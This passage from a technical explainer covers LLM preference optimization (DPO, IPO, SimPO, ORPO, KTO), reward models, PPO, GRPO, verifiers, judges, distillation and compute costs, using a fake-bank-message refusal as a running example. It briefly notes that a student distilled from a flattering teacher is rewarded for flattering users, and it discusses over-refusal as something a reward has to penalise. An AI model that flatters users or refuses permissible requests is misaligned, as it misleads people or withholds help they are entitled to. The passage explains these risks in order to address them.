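|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

The last row matters most in practice because a dataset often contains only one judgement for each pair. That judgement looks unanimous even if the next annotator would have chosen differently. Winata and colleagues report that DPO overfitted in a synthetic experiment where IPO could avoid it. The experiment used a simple choice problem with no text, so it confirms the mathematics but does not show how often overfitting harms a language model.

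IPO controls only the gap between two answers, so both can still become less likely, and it has the same trouble as DPO with answers missing from the data. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove another limitation of both methods in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, under fairly mild assumptions. If the reference model already answers some prompts exactly as people would want, in the right proportions, and answers others badly, neither method can improve the bad answers without making the good ones worse.

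This happens because both losses depend on the policy only through the gap, which is zero when the policy matches the reference model. For almost any set of preferences, a nonzero gap gives a lower loss, so the losses push the policy away from the reference model even on prompts where there was nothing to improve. The proof shows that some harm occurs, but not that it is large enough for a user to notice.

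### SimPO and ORPO drop the reference model

DPO and IPO need the reference model's probability for every answer in the data. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) does without it and scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens under the policy. In the following loss, |y| is the number of tokens in an answer:

L_SimPO = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| − β log π(y_l | x) / |y_l| − γ)

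SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length to reduce length bias. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms. A 10-token answer that averages −0.5 per token has a total of −5, while a 100-token answer that averages −0.3 has a total of −30. The longer answer scores much lower even though its tokens are more probable on average. DPO also sums its log-ratios over tokens, so an answer's length can affect the margin.

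The constant γ sets how far the preferred answer's average should lead the other's. If the two averages are equal, the loss for the pair is 0.693 when γ is zero and higher when γ is positive.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, note that SimPO takes less computation than DPO but relies on β and γ to limit how far the policy drifts, so these settings need care. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that no DPO variant significantly beat DPO. That study set SimPO's β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. The preferred answer then reaches the target only when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by 5, making its tokens about 148 times as likely on average. This high target may help explain why SimPO did significantly worse than DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

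ORPO also works without a reference model, but it keeps the SFT loss and adds a comparison to it. It first takes the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, *p*, which corresponds to the average log-probability that SimPO uses. It then converts *p* into odds, p / (1 − p), and compares the odds of the two answers:

L_ORPO = L_SFT(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))

If *p* is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.25 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 1/3. The comparison term is then 0.288 before multiplying by λ, compared with 0.693 when the odds are equal. The constant λ sets how much the comparison counts relative to imitation.

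ORPO aims to teach the answer and the preference in a single stage. SFT on preferred answers can also make similar rejected answers more likely, and the comparison term counters this. The SFT term penalizes any drop in the preferred answer's probability, which the DPO and IPO losses do not. If a preferred refusal and a rejected fake bank message both become less likely, the comparison term may improve, but the SFT term gets worse. Neither term directly measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so the developer loses direct control over that distance.

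Developers can add the SFT loss to other pairwise methods. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* combines it with IPO. Hugging Face's DPO program can combine several losses, and its documentation gives a recipe that weights DPO at 0.8, a loss for classifying answers as good or bad at 0.2, and SFT at 1.0.

### KTO learns from good and bad labels

All of these pairwise losses need two answers to the same prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for single answers labeled good or bad. They based it on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people make decisions under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain matters less to them, and a loss matters more than an equal gain, by a median factor of 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments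 on monetary gambles.

KTO keeps the reference point, *z₀*, but replaces the original curve with the logistic function σ, which is numerically more stable. For one labelled answer, the loss is

good answer: λ_D [1 − σ(β(ρ(y) − z₀))]

bad answer: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ(y)))]

The loss falls as a good answer's log-ratio rises above *z₀* or a bad answer's drops below it. The weights λ_D and λ_U control how much good and bad answers count, respectively. Both are 1 by default, so the default has no built-in loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from money. Prospect theory inspired the shape of the loss, but it is not evidence that the loss describes how people value answers.

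KTO treats the earlier example differently from DPO. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and *z₀* at 0, each answer starts with a loss of 0.5. If the good answer's log-ratio falls to −1, its loss rises to 0.525. If the bad answer's log-ratio falls to −6, its loss drops to 0.354. KTO therefore penalizes the good answer's decline, but it doesn't rule this outcome out, because the average loss over the two answers still falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

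### The reference point and how KTO estimates it

In theory, *z₀* is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the answers that the policy writes. It discourages crude ways of making good answers more likely. For example, if the policy raises the log-ratio of a good refusal by becoming more likely to refuse in general, the average can rise too, and the refusal's log-ratio increases little relative to *z₀*. To reduce the loss, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answer from its other output.

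Measuring this average exactly would require generating new answers from the policy. To avoid this, KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt. If a batch contained a question about baking bread and the bank request, for example, KTO would compare how likely the policy and the reference model are to answer the bread question with the bank refusal. It averages the log-ratios from these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. KTO uses the result, *z₀*, for every example in the batch and treats it as a fixed number when computing the update.

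Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. They don't use the correctly matched answers because people often chose those for being especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unrepresentative. The estimate adds some computation and needs at least two examples in a batch.

The reference point *z₀* seems to help in practice. In one experiment that trained a model called Zephyr on UltraFeedback, removing *z₀* lowered the score from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. If the model has already had SFT on the same good answers, however, the estimate of *z₀* quickly approaches zero, and developers can save computation by setting it to zero.

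### Unequal numbers of good and bad answers

A log of user feedback may contain ten complaints for every compliment, or the reverse. If both weights were 1, the larger group would dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of good answers) / (λ_U × number of bad answers) ≤ 1.5

With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, a developer could leave λ_U at 1 and set λ_D between 10 and 15. The total weight of the good answers would then be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones.

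To test this, the team discarded up to 90% of the good answers in the data for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and kept all the bad ones. At the most extreme ratio, they set λ_D to 13.33, and the KTO model still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs, as judged by GPT-4. Changing the weights can correct for an imbalance in numbers but can't make the remaining examples more varied. If all the remaining good answers concern baking, a larger λ_D does not show the model how to refuse a request for a fraudulent message.

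The recommended range also favours good answers slightly, because it came from tests that mostly rewarded correct or helpful output. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving more total weight to bad answers may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic text. A developer who wants to stop fake bank messages might therefore choose a ratio below 1, but the researchers' main experiments do not show how far below.

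### What is lost without a direct comparison

Both replies in a preference pair answer the same prompt. When an annotator compares two replies to the bank request, the difficulty of the request affects both, and the unknown term Z(x) cancels exactly. When replies are labeled separately, the good one may answer an easy prompt and the bad one a hard prompt. KTO has no second reply to the same prompt to cancel such differences, and its reference point is only a rough average over the batch.

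Nor can KTO learn which of two good refusals is better, since both carry the same label.

KTO also handles difficult examples differently from DPO. In DPO, the weight on a pair approaches 1 as the policy favours the rejected answer more strongly, reaching 0.993 at a margin of −5. In KTO, the corresponding factor is σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 near the reference point and drops to 0.007 when the scaled log-ratio of a good answer is 5 below it. KTO therefore nearly ignores good answers that are very unlikely under the policy. This helps if those answers are mislabelled, but if the labels are right and the behaviour is new to the model, the model may fail to learn it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

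"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also argues that KTO handles contradictory preferences better than DPO. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. With β at 0.1, DPO's ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the majority's answer over the minority's by about 58. If the reference model made the minority's answer 100 times as likely, that answer would still be more likely after training. With equal weights on desirable and undesirable examples, KTO's update raises the probability of the majority's answer relative to the minority's.

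This contrast is weaker than it appears, because DPO also moves towards the majority's choice, and the argument compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that settling disagreements in favour of the majority, as KTO does, conflicts with many theories of fairness.

Training without paired comparisons did little measurable harm in the KTO experiments. When the team split each pair into a good and a bad answer, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The split data still included both answers to each prompt. To check whether KTO was benefiting from this, the team trained a different model, Mistral-7B, on only one answer per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, compared with 60.0% for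 DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error were nearly 4 points each, so the test shows that KTO performed about as well as DPO, but not that it was better.

Independent results are less consistent. In Li's tests on school mathematics, KTO scored slightly above DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and below it on a 7-billion-parameter model. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback consists of good and bad labels, particularly in unequal numbers. They expect DPO to work better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

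## When is a reward model needed, and how is it used?

DPO, KTO and the other offline methods need no separate reward model in training because every answer in their data is already labelled. That changes when the policy writes new answers during training, because these answers are unlabelled and there are too many for people to judge. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, sampled 64 answers per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, so one pass through the set would produce about 9.2 million answers.

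Online training therefore needs an automatic scorer. A reward model is the most general kind, but a verifier, a judge model or a teacher model can sometimes take its place.

### Training a reward model on pairs

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model from a language model that had already gone through SFT. They removed its final layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number, *r*. The loss for one pair is

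L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is the DPO loss with the network's score in place of the policy's scaled log-ratio, and it assumes the same Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the network scores the refusal to the bank request at 0.3 and the fake message at 0.8. It then gives the annotator's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and −0.5, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

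Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then meant that an answer rated above the average demonstration, but the answer could still be unsafe.

To test how well reward models predict the choices of new people, the team split its contractors into five groups and trained each model on the choices of four. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the held-out group. Contractors agreed with one another about as often, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choices roughly as well as another contractor would.

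The reward model's accuracy applies to answers like those in the comparison data. As the policy changes, it may write answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* describes one remedy, which is to keep training the reward model on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10% of the older data. The team then makes the current policy the new reference model and continues training the policy.

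### One training step of PPO

PPO uses four networks:

| Network | Role in the step | Does PPO change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answer | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | No |
| Value network | Predicts, before each token, how much reward is still to come | Yes |

The step starts when the policy answers a prompt. Take the answer "Paris." from the earlier example, which has a KL penalty of 0.14 points. Suppose the whole penalty falls on the word, which the policy generated with a probability of 0.5, and none on the full stop. The reward model's score, say 1.0, is added only at the last token.

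PPO next compares the reward that followed each token with the value network's prediction. The difference, called the token's advantage, shows whether the reward was higher or lower than predicted. The predictions below are invented. Practical versions of PPO usually smooth the calculation over several tokens.

| Token | Reward at this token | Reward from here on | Predicted reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
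| Paris | −0.14 | 0.86 | 0.60 | +0.26 |
| . | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

Finally, PPO updates the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It also moves the value network's predictions towards the rewards that followed. Without those predictions, an answer to an easy prompt would be strongly reinforced just because almost any answer to that prompt scores well.

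PPO also limits how much the policy can gain from one batch of answers. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy wrote it, and clips the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. "Paris" has a positive advantage and started at 0.5, so raising its probability above 0.6 brings no further benefit from this batch. The limit matters when developers reuse a batch for several updates, since the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update and clipping has no effect.

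*DeepSeekMath* points out that the value network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train because it must predict the outcome at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

### GRPO and the four-answer example

GRPO drops the value network and compares answers to the same prompt with one another. The policy writes a group of answers, the scorer gives each a number, and GRPO converts the numbers into advantages:

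advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a math problem and only the first is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update then works as in PPO, except that GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

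| Scores | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All equal | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The exact values depend on the implementation. Dividing by the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, gives +1.5 and −0.5. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide, which gives +0.75 and −0.25.

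Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when the scores come from a reward model. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a difference that may be noise causes as large an update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Subtracting only the mean would leave advantages of less than 0.01.

If all the sampled answers to a prompt get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them. This is common. In one experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, roughly half the mathematics problems in each batch dropped out because the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect.

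Developers therefore choose prompts that the model can sometimes solve. For the main reasoning stage in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used only 3,995 problems, each with a verifier, and chose problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable for the model. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a later family that also handles images. For that family, the team had an early version of its best model answer each image-based problem 16 times and discarded the problems it never got right.

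The bank request would be just as useless for training if the policy wrote a fake message every time, because every response would score 0, and equal scores don't make the policy more likely to refuse.

Removing the value network doesn't necessarily hurt results. In causal reasoning experiments by Chen and colleagues, PPO raised accuracy by 41.1 percentage points over the model's starting score, and GRPO, which has no value network, raised it by 42.5. The experiments covered one model and a narrow set of tasks, and the two runs used different KL penalties.

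### Online DPO

Online DPO builds preference pairs from the scorer's ratings. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the program pairs the best with the worst and applies the ordinary DPO loss. The updated policy then answers the next prompts. The update treats the sampled answers as fixed text, as offline DPO does with answers from a file.

A verifier scores each answer 1 or 0, so several answers can tie for best or worst. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues therefore paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer, both drawn at random, and skipped the prompt if either kind was missing. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one is paired with one of the three wrong ones, and the other two go unused. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one made no substantial difference.

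Online DPO uses only the ranking of the answers. If the best answer scores 2.0 and the worst scores 1.9, the pair counts as much as it would if the worst scored −3.0, so the scorer does not need a meaningful scale.

A reward model can choose between answers instead of scoring them. In online AI feedback, which Winata and colleagues describe, the model being trained writes two answers and another language model picks the better one. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that these binary choices limit the method, and trains on a numerical reward from the judging model instead.

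### Verifiers

A verifier replaces the reward model where a program can check the result. The check can require more than comparing two strings. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues used a mathematical checker that accepts 1/2 when the reference answer is 0.5. They also removed problems that ask for a proof, which are hard to check by matching answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without useful reasoning.

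Verifiers reduce the data a developer has to prepare. Chen and colleagues rewarded a correct final answer and the required format, so PPO and GRPO needed only questions and final answers. SFT on the same questions also needed written-out reasoning.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods with the company's library, includes several rewards written as ordinary code. One penalises repeated phrases, and another scores short correct answers higher than long ones. DeepSeek-R1's developers used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and also rewarded the model for not mixing languages. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they added a final round of reinforcement learning based on human preferences.

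Training with one kind of scorer may do little for behaviour that it does not measure, or may even harm it. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with online DPO, using a verifier for mathematics problems and a reward model for everyday requests:

| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
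| Mathematics with a verifier | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Everyday requests with a reward model | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% |

The table does not isolate the scorer's effect, because the prompts changed too. It does show that one run can combine the two kinds of reward and keep nearly all the benefit of each.

### Judge models and written rules

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to choose the less harmful of two answers. Those choices then train a reward model. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) use narrower rules. A judge model checks statements about the answer, such as whether it contains an apology or lectures the user, and a formula turns the results into a score.

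Writing such rules takes precision. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that sorts answers into refusals and non-refusals, which are used for evaluation and not as a reward. An answer that redirects the user to something safe counts as a refusal only if it also explicitly declines. For example, "I can't help trick people into sharing their PINs, but I can explain how to spot such messages" is a refusal, but it would not be one without the first clause, even though the shorter answer gives the fraudster no more help. A developer who used this rule to reward refusals of harmful requests would penalise the shorter answer, although it is safe.

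The same rule cannot determine whether refusing was appropriate, so a reward would also need instructions that penalise over-refusal.

Judges are also useful for open-ended work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, a task with no correct answer to match. The expert is a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which can spend up to 32,000 tokens reasoning before it gives feedback and a score. The experiments use expert scoring of every answer as the upper benchmark, but the paper describes this as impractical for ordinary training. In its method, another copy of Haiku does most of the scoring, guided by a limited amount of written feedback from the expert.

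After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the Qwen team ran a broader reinforcement learning stage with a reward system covering more than 20 tasks. Each task had its own scoring criteria, apparently because a single general definition of a good answer was not enough.

### A teacher model's probabilities

On-policy distillation takes its reward from a second language model, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. Here the student writes the answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for one token as

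log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

Suppose the student begins its reply to the bank request with "Dear", the opening of a fake message, and gives this word a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.30. If the student instead begins with "I", also at 0.5, and the teacher gives that word 0.8, the reward is +0.47. The student gets a separate signal at every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one number for the whole answer. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system, notes that developers can combine this signal with an ordinary task reward.

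Summing this reward over each answer and averaging over the student's answers gives the negative KL divergence of the student from the teacher. On-policy distillation is therefore a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model, and it can work without any other reward.

Recent open models use the method in different ways. The table draws on *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026), and on the developers' own reports, including the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

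| Model | Teachers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL models | Stronger models | To improve small models without repeating the full pipeline |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in different domains | To combine their skills in one model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten models | To combine their skills in one model |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | To combine their skills in one model |
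| GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Models from different training stages | To combine abilities or recover those that later stages weakened |

These systems differ in how much information they take from the teacher. According to *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), most large multi-teacher systems compare the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student wrote. DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2 compare them for every token in the vocabulary, which gives a fuller signal but is harder to run at scale.

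Tests support the method in some settings but not all. *MOPD* (2026) combined specialists in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and closed 91–95% of the gap between student and teacher in every domain. It beat the next-best way of combining them by 5.5 points on a normalised scale. Training was stable only when the teachers shared the student's origin.

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that a teacher's signal often worked better on answers the student had written before training than on answers it wrote during training. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* cites another study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched the multi-teacher method. The value of a teacher's probabilities may therefore not depend on the student generating answers during training.

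Distillation also requires a teacher. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers first trained each specialist teacher with rewards suited to its domain, so they still needed a scorer, but at an earlier stage.

### Which behaviours have which scorer

| Behaviour | Available scorer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer in mathematics | Verifier with a reference answer | Bad reasoning can reach the right answer |
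| Working code | Verifier that runs tests | The tests cover only some cases |
| Required format | Verifier with a rule | The content goes unchecked |
| Helpfulness and tone | Reward model or judge | People disagree |
| Refusing harmful requests | Reward model or judge | Harm depends on the request and its likely use |
| Honesty | No direct scorer; verifiers can check some facts | Nobody can read off what the model believes |

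A teacher's probabilities can provide the reward for any row in the table, but that reward is only as good as the teacher's own behavior. If the teacher flatters users, the student is rewarded for flattering them in the same way.

Honesty is the hardest quality to measure. Ouyang and colleagues point out that measuring it would mean comparing a model's answer with its belief about the correct answer, which they had no way to infer. They measured truthfulness instead, by checking for invented information and testing the model on questions that invite common falsehoods. A verifier can't infer the model's beliefs either. If it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, it rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer the model knew, and gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a confident falsehood.

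Harm is hard to judge because it depends on how people use an answer. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to label potentially harmful answers, but this required too much speculation, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. People and judge models can answer narrow questions more consistently, but a polite and plausible message from a fake bank could pass both of these checks.

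### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model can improve answers without further training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes *N* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The benefit depends on how often the model already produces a good answer. If it refuses the bank request 20% of the time, four independent answers include at least one refusal 59% of the time, and 16 answers do 97% of the time. When there is a refusal among the answers, the user sees one if the reward model scores refusals above fake messages. If the model refuses only once in a thousand attempts, 16 answers include a refusal less than 2% of the time.

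Best-of-N also limits how far the output can move from the original model. The KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for four answers and 1.84 for 16. A larger N gives the reward model, including any mistakes it makes, more influence over the output. Best-of-N also requires generating and scoring N answers for every request, whereas PPO and GRPO do that work during training. Rejection sampling avoids repeating the work by fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers.

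Developers can also use reward-model scores to choose between models or prompts. Ouyang and colleagues selected their final SFT model partly by its reward-model score, even though further training had made it worse at predicting held-out demonstrations. Two of the researchers also held a contest, spending an hour each, to find the best introductory text for making the original GPT-3 follow instructions. The text with the highest reward-model score won.

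## What does it cost to generate answers during training?

Online training needs more computing resources than offline training because it usually keeps more networks in memory and the policy has to generate the answers it learns from. Generating the answers normally adds the larger overhead, which grows with their length.

### Networks in memory and passes per example

A forward pass runs text through a network and gives its outputs, such as the probability of each token. A backward pass calculates how each weight should change, and takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Training the policy requires both, while a frozen network such as the reference model needs only forward passes.

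A frozen network also takes much less memory than one in training. In a common set-up, a frozen network needs 2 bytes per weight, while one in training needs about 16, because training also requires storing a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages for each weight. A model with 7 billion weights therefore takes 14 GB when frozen and about 112 GB in training.

The table below shows the computation needed for one record of each method's data, assuming that every network has 7 billion weights, GRPO generates four answers per prompt, and each answer is used for one update.

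| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory | Answers written | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 112 GB | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| KTO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB | 1 | 4 | 2 |

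Two of KTO's forward passes go to the mismatched answer that it uses to estimate its reference point.

Developers can often keep fewer models loaded. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, save them and unload the model. GRPO needs no reward model if a verifier scores the answers, and *RollPacker* (2025) describes the reference model as optional. Without these two models, GRPO loads only the model being trained, as SFT does.

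Generation also needs memory for a cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model does not recompute them. *NgramRL* (2026) notes that this cache takes up memory that the policy, its gradients and the optimizer's data also need. Many systems also load a second copy of the policy into a program built for fast generation. Lanchantin and colleagues ran that program on 8 GPUs and used a separate 32 for training. They also point out that an online DPO update processes only one pair of answers per prompt, which takes less memory than the whole group of answers that GRPO processes.

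### Why writing is slower than reading

To generate "Paris.", the policy needs one forward pass for the word and another for the full stop. The second pass cannot start until the first has finished, because its input includes the word. When the policy or a reference model scores a finished answer, all the tokens are already known, so one forward pass gives all their probabilities. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 sequential passes to generate and one to score.

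Each of those passes also does little computation relative to the data it moves. The GPU has to read all the weights from memory to produce one more token, which means reading 14 GB for the 7-billion-weight model. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this repeated loading of weights and caches as the main limit on generation speed. Generating many answers at once helps because each reading of the weights then produces a token for every answer.

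Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO and timed answer generation and log-probability recomputation on the same hardware. In an average step, generating the answers took 133.6 seconds, more than seven times the 17.9 seconds spent recomputing their log-probabilities. The update, including its backward passes, took 31.4 seconds.

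### The share of training time

Generation accounted for 72% of that step. Other measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from about half to more than 95%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), which used a small model, reported the lowest shares. *SRT* (2026) and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reported intermediate shares, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reported the highest.

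| Source | Model or task | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Requests from a production service | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | The same service, with long reasoning | 58% |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | 1.5B model on four GPUs | At least 50% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7B model, first 20 steps | 58–71% |
| *SRT* | 1.5B model, average of four algorithms | 65% |
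| Iso and colleagues | 8B models, mathematics | 66–72% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

Answer length explains much of the spread in these figures. Most of them also come from researchers who were proposing ways to speed up generation and so had reason to test workloads where it is slow. A developer who trains on short answers can expect a figure nearer the top of the table.

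In ordinary synchronous training, the update can't start until the last answer in the batch is complete, so part of the time is spent waiting. *EfficientRollout* recorded one step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which half the answers were complete after 10 seconds and 99% after 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds. For three-quarters of the generation time, the hardware was working on fewer than 1% of the answers.

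Other answers are complete but useless for training because every answer in their GRPO group got the same score. Gholipour and colleagues cite GRESO, a method that uses each prompt's past scores to predict which prompts will produce such groups, and skips them. It reduced the number of generated answers by a factor of 3.35 and halved training time.

### The OXRL study

These shares describe single training steps, but the total compute also depends on how many steps a method needs and how much the model improves. Li compared methods on both. Li's OXRL program runs 51 post-training algorithms on the same code, so that offline methods differ only in their loss functions. Li did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models already trained to follow instructions. The main task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing.

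SFT used the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of model-generated answers. The online method, SGRPO, is a variant of GRPO with four generated answers per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, by model size.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
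| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |

Online training gave the best result at 1.5B but not at 0.5B, where SFT and DPO did slightly better for about a ninetieth of the computation:

| Model | Method | GPU-hours | Points gained | GPU-hours per point |
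|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | SFT or DPO | 0.07 | 14.4 | 0.005 |
| 0.5B | SGRPO | 6.1 | 12.9 | 0.47 |
| 1.5B | SFT | 0.23 | 23.2 | 0.010 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 0.33 | 17.9 | 0.018 |
| 1.5B | SGRPO | 2.8 | 26.8 | 0.10 |

At 1.5B, the online run used 12 times as much GPU time as SFT and gained 3.6 points more. Li reports ratios of 46 for the smaller model and 6 for the larger, but these compare clock time and ignore the second GPU that each online run used. The online run also took longer on the smaller model than on the larger one, 183 minutes against 84, and Li does not explain why. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight, although online training used far more GPU time than SFT at both sizes. Sequences in these runs were at most 512 tokens long, so the gap would probably be wider for a reasoning model, which writes longer answers.

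Online training also failed in ways that offline training did not. Two other GRPO variants, which changed how the update treats the tokens of an answer, reached only 39.6% and 5.2% with the 1.5B model, and the second score was far below the starting model's.

Online training had an advantage only on the task the models had trained on. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5B parameters all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, and SGRPO came fourth. On three tests of general reasoning, their averages were within half a point of one another and close to the starting model's.

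Changing the DPO loss brought no clear benefit. Li trained 1.5B-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Even ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. Li also used each variant's published default settings, which may not have suited the task.

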